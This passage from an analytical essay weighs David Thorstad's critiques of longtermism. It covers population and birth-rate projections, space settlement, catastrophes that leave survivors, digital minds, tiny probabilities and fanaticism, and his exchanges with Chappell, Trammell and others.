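|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² |
| Earth (MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

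At a risk of 20% per century, the expected number of people in the Milky Way scenario falls by more than 99.99999999%, to 4 × 10²⁵. That is still forty times Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for the whole future, although theirs already allows for the chance that humanity never settles the galaxy. But Thorstad spreads the population evenly over time, as if the galaxy were full from the start, and he notes that this favours his opponents. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would need hundreds of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, and at a constant 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of surviving just 100,000 years is about one in 10⁹⁷.

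All these totals depend on people filling the space available. In rich countries, however, food and land no longer determine how many children people have, and birth rates have fallen well below the level that keeps a population stable. In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) follow the United Nations projection to 2100 and then suppose that every country converges on 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. About 120 billion people have been born so far, but in this scenario fewer than 30 billion more ever would be, which would reduce MacAskill's five million stick figures to three.

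The exact rate hardly affects this result. At 1.66 children per woman, annual births fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 10 million by 2445. At South America's rate of 1.8, this takes until 2660, and at East Asia's 1.2 it happens by 2280. Geruso and Spears also found that women's average number of children over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 in 27 countries with reliable records, and has not since risen above 2 in any of them. They cite Raftery and Ševčíková's forecast of a 90% chance that world fertility will stay below replacement until 2300.

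One reply is that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will make up a growing share of the population. Geruso and Spears answer that fertility is falling in these groups too, and that many of their children adopt other ways of life. In one simulation, a small group that kept its birth rate very high took about seven centuries to have a major effect on world population.

These answers are convincing for the next few centuries, but Thorstad disputes calculations that run for millions of years. Seven centuries is very short on that scale, and a population of a million that grew by a tenth each generation would reach ten billion in about 3,000 years. Geruso and Spears find it silly to follow their curve down to the last couple. They worry more that a much smaller population might be unable to sustain a complex economy or survive a disaster. In an overview of the published chapter, *Depopulation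 and longtermism*, Geruso (2025) calls depopulation a risk and leaves open whether the population would later stabilise.

New technology might also make children easier to have and raise. Thorstad replies that washing machines, disposable nappies, fertility treatment and shorter working hours have not stopped the decline. Artificial wombs and robot nannies would be a bigger change, but Geruso and Spears doubt that anyone can count on them arriving within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers falls sharply.

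Ord thinks carrying capacity is a rough but defensible guide, and probably better than projecting today's birth rates over millions of years. He argues that adding a scenario of permanent decline would barely change the expected number of people. With a 90% chance of decline and a 10% chance of MacAskill's five million stick figures, the average would indeed fall only tenfold. Thorstad's best answer is that a recovery in birth rates need not fill the Earth, let alone the galaxy. That leaves a wide range of possible populations, and demography gives little guidance on how to divide the probability among them.

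### Slower settlement of space

Thorstad also tests a model in which humanity does keep expanding. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. One provides 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The other raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by a small amount, *p*. Survivors then settle space in all directions at speed *s*, one-tenth of the speed of light, until they die out, with a constant probability *r* each year. As Thorstad presents it, the expected gain from the long-term option is:

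p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ n(st)] e^(−rt) dt

Here vₑ is the value produced on Earth, vₛ is the value produced around each settled star (5% of Earth's), and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance settlers have reached by time *t*. The long-term option is better if *r* is below 0.000135, or about 1.34% a century.

Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on a new planet until it became crowded. He assumes this takes a thousand years and that the next star is typically five light-years away, so humanity spreads at only 0.005 times the speed of light. The annual risk must now be below 0.0000145, or about 0.145% a century. He considers even this generous, because many stars have no habitable planet. But the most restless settlers determine how fast the frontier moves, and they might leave before their planet was full.

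Cutting the speed of settlement to a twentieth lowers the risk threshold by a factor of only nine or ten. Within the galaxy, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of distance, so their expected value is roughly proportional to s³/r⁴, where s is the speed and r is the risk per century. The correction changes the result only for someone who estimates the long-run risk at between 0.145% and 1.34% a century. The long-term option loses at both speeds if the risk is 20%, and wins at both if it is 0.01%.

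### Catastrophes that leave survivors

If the size of the population matters this much, projects that raise it could matter as much as projects that prevent extinction. Longtermists have usually given special priority to preventing extinction because of a comparison by Parfit. He argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, since only extinction rules out all later generations. The comparison assumes that the survivors' descendants would eventually restore the population.

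Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, question that assumption. The final version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025. They imagine governments that care only about people now alive and spend on each danger until another dollar would do equal good anywhere. A donor who also cares about future people should then compare dangers by what they call the long-term value ratio:

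long-term value ratio = share of all current and future lives lost ÷ share of current lives lost

The ratio of the share of future lives lost to the share of people killed is 1 for extinction. Consider a catastrophe that kills 10% of people. If the population recovers and only 1% of future lives are lost, the ratio is 0.1, and preventing extinction is the better use of money. If the population stays 10% smaller than it would have been, the ratio is 1, and preventing either catastrophe is equally worthwhile.

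Whether the population recovers depends on why people have children. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors of a plague have more land each, so they have more children until the land is full again. If social norms determine family size, survivors don't have more children and the loss is permanent. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of modern fertility, survivors are wealthier but also earn higher wages, so they give up more income when they spend time on children. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, a shock that kills a large share of the population can lower the long-run population by an even larger share.

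Alexandrie distinguishes these pure population shocks from all-factor shocks, which destroy people, machines and natural resources in equal proportion. A nuclear war might kill half the population and destroy half of everything else. Wages and wealth per person would stay the same, so none of the models would predict a rise in fertility. The population would remain half as large as it would otherwise have been.

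If saving lives today permanently raised the population, that would challenge the special priority of preventing extinction, though extinction would be no less bad. The future may then matter even more to present decisions. Alexandrie and Eden estimate that saving one life and adding a typical person's share of capital costs about $45,000. If this permanently raised the population by one part in eight billion, and the future held 10²⁴ people, each $100 would add about 275 billion lives. That is more than a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic preparation. Alexandrie and Eden urge caution about this result, which depends on a tiny change in today's population lasting as long as humanity exists.

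There are good reasons to doubt such persistence. Even if recovery took a thousand years, the long-run loss would be very small in a future of a million years. Malthusian limits could also return if high-fertility groups spread. The ratio also depends on governments having already spent sensibly on every danger. If they neglect the risk of extinction, as longtermists believe, a dollar spent on preventing it may buy more than the ratio implies. Donors can also rarely choose the size of the catastrophe they prevent. For example, better vaccines lower the risk of both mild and extreme pandemics.

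### Digital minds

Thorstad leaves digital minds out of his population estimates because it is uncertain whether they are possible, how likely anyone is to create them, and how much their lives would be worth. He also notes that their population might follow different rules from ours. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that anyone with enough hardware can copy a program quickly and exactly. As long as the copies earn enough to pay for more hardware, population growth that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime.

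Thorstad concedes that digital populations could matter greatly. Programmers could make them value expansion, so they might come much closer than humans to filling the available space. This possibility is a serious weakness in the demographic correction, because we can learn little about beings that copy themselves from evidence about why people have few children.

Counting digital minds also weakens the correction for later risk. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that even a civilisation doomed to end within 10,000 years might first create an enormous number of happy digital minds. At a risk of 20% a century, a cut of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is worth only 500 lives if ten billion people live in each century. If each century held 10¹⁹ lives, as in the solar-system scenario, the same cut would be worth 500 billion. Waiting two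 centuries for such a population would reduce the gain by only about a third. A commenter replied that the case for reducing risk then rests on more assumptions than before, which would make it less attractive to many people, including funders.

Thorstad also points out that people who value vast digital populations may have reason to promote the development and safety of those populations, even at the expense of future humans. He leaves readers to decide what to make of this consequence.

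## Tiny probabilities and the charge of fanaticism

Later extinction risk and low birth rates make a vast future less likely, but they do not rule one out. Even a small chance of 10³⁰ future people could outweigh everything else in an expected value calculation, depending on how small the chance is.

### How fast probabilities fall

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that for most acts the chance of an enormous long-term effect is too small to matter. Larger effects are usually less likely than smaller ones, so their contribution to expected value depends on how fast the probability falls as the effect grows. Suppose an act has a 10% chance of saving ten people, and each tenfold increase in the number saved divides the chance by 100. The possible effects then add 1 life, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected value, which never reaches 1.2. If each tenfold increase divides the chance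 by only 5, they add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total has no limit. Thorstad calls the faster kind of fall "rapid diminution".

His evidence comes from economists who look for lasting effects of historical events and often find none. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the worst-hit areas did not differ measurably from the least affected in population, poverty or consumption. Thorstad names two other factors that limit the scope of longtermism. The first is washing out, where possible benefits and harms cancel because nobody can predict which will occur. The second is option unawareness, where an excellent option exists but the person choosing has not thought of it.

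### The asteroid exception

Thorstad concedes the Spaceguard Survey may escape all three, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and Congress knew of a workable programme. He doubts that work on pandemics or AI is similar, because the evidence is thinner and the efforts can backfire. Effective altruists, who look for the most cost-effective ways to do good, put at least $30 million into OpenAI to try to make the industry safer. Thorstad suggests they may have helped to fund a company that will build dangerous systems.

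Thorstad's figure of about $7 per expected future life does not follow from his inputs. He assumes a catastrophic impact once in 6,000 centuries, a one-in-a-million chance that such an impact would cause extinction, 10¹³ future lives, and a cost of $70 million. These inputs give about 1,700 expected lives, at $42,000 each. The $7 figure results only if one leaves out the 1-in-6,000 chance of an impact. It appears in his 2021 working paper and in the manuscript that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* accepted. At $42,000 a life, the survey is about a tenth as cost-effective as bednets, so it is not an exception on this lowest population estimate. It matches bednets if the future holds about 10¹⁴ people.

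Philip Trammell, the economist who wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* with Aschenbrenner, thinks a single long-term project that does enough good would defeat Thorstad's argument. He said so in May 2025, in the discussion under David Mathers's *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (2025). Anyone giving money can choose the Planetary Society or the B612 Foundation, which support asteroid monitoring. Trammell takes Greaves and MacAskill to have argued that such a gift does more than twice as much good in the long run as GiveWell's best charity does in the short run. If that is right, he thinks, longtermism is true of every decision about where to give money, even if most long-term projects perform badly.

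Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that longtermists do not give their own money to asteroid monitoring, so the example does little to justify what they do fund. Trammell answered that he was only denying that Thorstad had shown the scope of longtermism to be narrow, not defending work on AI risk. A commenter called David T questioned the example itself, arguing that asteroid monitoring may already have the money it needs and that it achieves little if AI is likely to kill everyone within a few decades. Trammell accepted these as reasonable doubts but could not find them in Thorstad's paper.

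Trammell's argument is valid, but its premise requires a large future. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, finding the remaining large asteroids does twice as much good as bednets only if there will be about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ people. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a century, a population of ten billion on Earth would produce only about 10¹³ people. The main argument of *Three mistakes* is therefore the objection that Trammell finds missing from *The scope of longtermism*.

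### One per cent of a vast future

In *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that calling the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" does not defeat longtermism. Someone who is 99% sure of a model in which little is at stake should still act on the other 1% if the stakes there are high enough. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic must show that the high-stakes futures are vanishingly unlikely, or that equally weighty bad futures cancel them out. Chappell accepts that some claims deserve vanishingly low probabilities, which is why he dismisses Pascal's muggers.

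Thorstad's time of perils model can put numbers on this. Suppose that a project cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18%. If the danger ends after two centuries and later risk is 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160*v*, where *v* is the value of one century. If the risk stays at 20%, it is worth 0.1*v*. Someone who gives the favourable future a probability of 1% should value the cut at:

0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 1.7v

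That is seventeen times its value without the favourable future. The favourable future accounts for more than half the total unless its probability is below about 1 in 1,600. This threshold is lower if the later centuries are safer.

| Later risk per century | Gain in the favourable future | Expected gain at 1% probability | Probability below which the favourable future supplies less than half |
|---|---|---|---|
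| 0.01% | 160v | 1.7v | 1 in 1,600 |
| One in a million | 16,000v | 160v | 1 in 160,000 |
| One in 100 million | 1.6 million v | 16,000v | 1 in 16 million (about 6 in 100 million) |

A 1% chance is not enough by itself. In the top row, it adds only 1.6*v*, which leaves the project far short of the 160*v* that Thorstad allows might be astronomical. In the bottom row, it is ample, but the claim about later risk is much stronger and deserves a lower probability. A one-in-a-million chance of that future also adds only 1.6*v*. Thorstad's position requires probabilities to fall at least about this fast as the imagined future gets safer, which is rapid diminution again.

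Bentham's Bulldog thinks nobody can be confident that probability shrinks in proportion to value. Anyone with any doubt about this must give some weight to models in which it does not, and those models then dominate the average. He starts from an estimate of 10⁵² future people and gives it a 0.01% chance of being right. He then assumes a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible and a 10% chance that humanity would survive other dangers long enough to reach it, which leaves 10⁴⁶ expected lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by only 10⁻²⁰ would still save 10²⁶ expected lives. Accounting for birth rates, with a 1% chance that people will try to create as large a population as they can, lowers the estimate by a further factor of only 100.

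He adds that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value of the future infinite. But as one commenter pointed out, every option carries some chance of infinite value, so every option has infinite expected value and the calculation cannot rank them.

### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad answered both critics in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He calls their move the nontrivial probability gambit. When someone doubts a claim, its defender offers no new evidence but assigns the claim a probability that is small yet large enough to save the conclusion.

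Thorstad compares this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The many gods objection is that we can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He thinks the right response is to argue that this scenario is implausible, not to invent a pleasant future to balance it, and he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He wants longtermists to argue in the same way about how plausible their own scenarios are compared with the alternatives.

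He also thinks detailed claims about the far future start with very low probabilities. Countless such claims conflict with one another, so most must be very unlikely. The versions of the time of perils hypothesis that support very high values combine several claims: risk is now 10–20% a century, it will drop within a few centuries, the drop will be four or five orders of magnitude, and risk will then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. Thorstad says it is not obvious that the combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁵.

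But uncertainty about the probability favours his opponents. Someone who finds 1%, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁵ equally credible should use the average, which is about a third of 1%. To get 10⁻¹⁵ from four claims, one would have to give each a probability of about 1 in 5,600 on average, assuming the claims before it are true. A probability that low is hard to defend for the claim that present risk is high, which longtermists support with a good deal of argument.

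Mathers doubts that the hypothesis deserves an ultra-low probability and gave several reasons why the carols are a poor comparison. Many different histories would count as a time of perils, while the carols are one very specific scenario. More importantly, people want to avoid disasters and will probably want this for as long as they exist, which gives them a lasting reason to bring about the safe future but not the carols.

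Risk may also not need to fall as abruptly as Thorstad describes. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* first argued that any sizeable chance of a very long future requires absurdly low risk in later centuries, but withdrew the objection after noticing that a gradual decline is enough. Suppose that risk falls in inverse proportion to the number of centuries, from 20% this century to 10% in the next, 2% in the tenth and 0.2% in the hundredth. Humanity would then have about a 3% chance of lasting a billion years, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth roughly 10,000*v*. The risk itself has to fall, though. If the true risk is constant but unknown, survivors will lower their estimates of it as the centuries pass, but the cut will still have been worth only 0.1*v*.

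### Who has to prove what

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread his post, which was about how to reason under uncertainty. He said that the 1% was an illustration and that he was not trying to persuade people who consider the hypothesis negligible. He also rejected Thorstad's view of the burden of proof. Chappell finds Shulman's case for lasting safety reasonably plausible, and thinks it extreme to be sure that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years. Each man finds the other's starting assumptions hard to believe, and Chappell argued that neither may treat his own as the default. He added that an implausible event, such as a house fire, can still be likely enough to insure against.

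Thorstad answered on 29 December that his academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that some of them do not accept expected value theory. He leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because his arguments do not establish any particular number. If he concluded that the time of perils hypothesis had a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, readers would rightly object that he had not supported that figure. He calls the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" to let readers decide how weak it is. He said that journals most often reject his criticisms because referees or editors consider the longtermist claims too weak to deserve a reply.

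Chappell responded that he had never asked for a personal probability. He objected that the paper gave the impression that longtermism fails if the time of perils is merely unlikely. Mathers went back to the paper and agreed that it did not make the distinction clear, though he doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood it.

Chappell is right about the wording of the 2022 paper, and Thorstad's reply does not fully answer his complaint. If the arguments are too weak to support any particular probability, they do not support one below 1 in 1,600 either. But Chappell has not shown that the probability is above that level, and says he was not trying to. Their disagreement depends on evidence about long-run safety, and neither of them offered new evidence in this exchange.

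### When is a probability too small?

Fanaticism is the view that a big enough prize can outweigh any improbability. Relying on a small chance of a vast benefit does not require this view, and Greaves and MacAskill argue that longtermists do not need it. They put the chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 or more. By comparison, cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and wearing a helmet to reduce that risk is not considered fanatical. Rendall likewise concludes in *Extinction risk and longtermism* that, given a 5–10% chance of lasting safety, there is no need to appeal to tiny probabilities.

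These odds are for society as a whole. A $100 share of the $1 billion would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of making the difference. Someone who wants to ignore tiny probabilities therefore has to decide where to put the cutoff and whether to judge each donation alone or as part of the joint effort. Thorstad cites suggested cutoffs of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from the mathematician Émile Borel, and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. His post describes Monton's paper as a defence of fanaticism, but Monton opposes it, since ignoring probabilities below a cutoff means turning down some gambles however large the prize. *The scope of longtermism* correctly lists him among the critics of fanaticism.

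Thorstad replies to Greaves and MacAskill that the best-case scenarios depend on much more than averting one catastrophe, because later risk must also fall and stay low. He adds philosophical doubts, such as whether expected value is the right guide to action and whether duties to present people take priority. He argues that these conditions and doubts together can push the probability below even Monton's cutoff.

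These doubts would have to be very strong, because getting from 1 in 100,000 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ means dividing the probability by 20 billion. Five more requirements, each with an independent 1% chance of being met, would leave it at 10⁻¹⁵, still twice the cutoff. With Borel's cutoff, a single requirement with a 5% chance would be enough. Thorstad's philosophical doubts also differ in kind from the others, because a cutoff applies to the chance that an act will produce some outcome, and doubts about expected value theory do not make the act less likely to prevent extinction.

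Bentham's Bulldog instead argues that people who are unsure whether fanaticism is correct should mostly act as if it were, because the stakes are much higher if it is. But this argument relies on weighing moral theories by their expected stakes, so an improbable theory can outweigh the others if its stakes are high enough. Someone who rejects fanaticism about ordinary gambles has little reason to accept it when choosing between moral theories.

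The gambit is also less useful for showing what people ought to do, because the stakes-sensitivity argument would not apply to a project that is only slightly better than the alternatives after several discounts.

### Shedding zeroes

Thorstad told Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he was combining his papers into a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, and in December he still described it as a manuscript. He distrusts "one-shot" objections, which try to refute longtermism with a single strong claim. The book instead combines many overlapping challenges that rest on more modest assumptions, then argues for working on nearer-term problems. He calls this strategy "shedding zeroes" because each challenge is meant to cut the value of long-term projects by some orders of magnitude. He says the case for longtermism might survive one appeal to a small probability, but not a dozen.

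The number of discounts needed to overturn the longtermist conclusion depends on the assumed number of future lives. With 10²⁴ future lives, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate makes AI safety 40 trillion times better than bednets. It would take seven independent discounts, each to 1% of the previous value, to make AI safety worse than bednets. With 10¹⁸ future lives, it would take four. Assuming 10⁵² lives raises the 10²⁴ estimate by a factor of 10²⁸, but the low probability of so large a population may already cancel most of that increase.

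The discounts multiply in full only if the claims must all be true and are independent. Suppose lasting safety and a vast digital population each have a 1% chance. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 10,000. But AI capable of keeping civilisation safe might also make digital minds easy to create. If lasting safety would make a vast digital population 50% likely, the chance of both is 1 in 200. Where either of two developments would be enough, their chances roughly add. If AI enforcement and distant settlements each had a 1% chance of securing humanity's survival, the chance of at least one succeeding could be nearly 2%.

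Overlapping challenges can also reduce the estimate twice for the same reason. Greaves and MacAskill's 10²⁴ is an average that already allows for the chance that humanity never leaves Earth, so a critic cannot reduce it again merely because space settlement is unlikely. But some connections between the claims would weaken the longtermist's position. The technology needed to support enormous populations might keep the risk of extinction high. The chance of both a vast population and lasting safety would then be lower than the product of the two separate chances.
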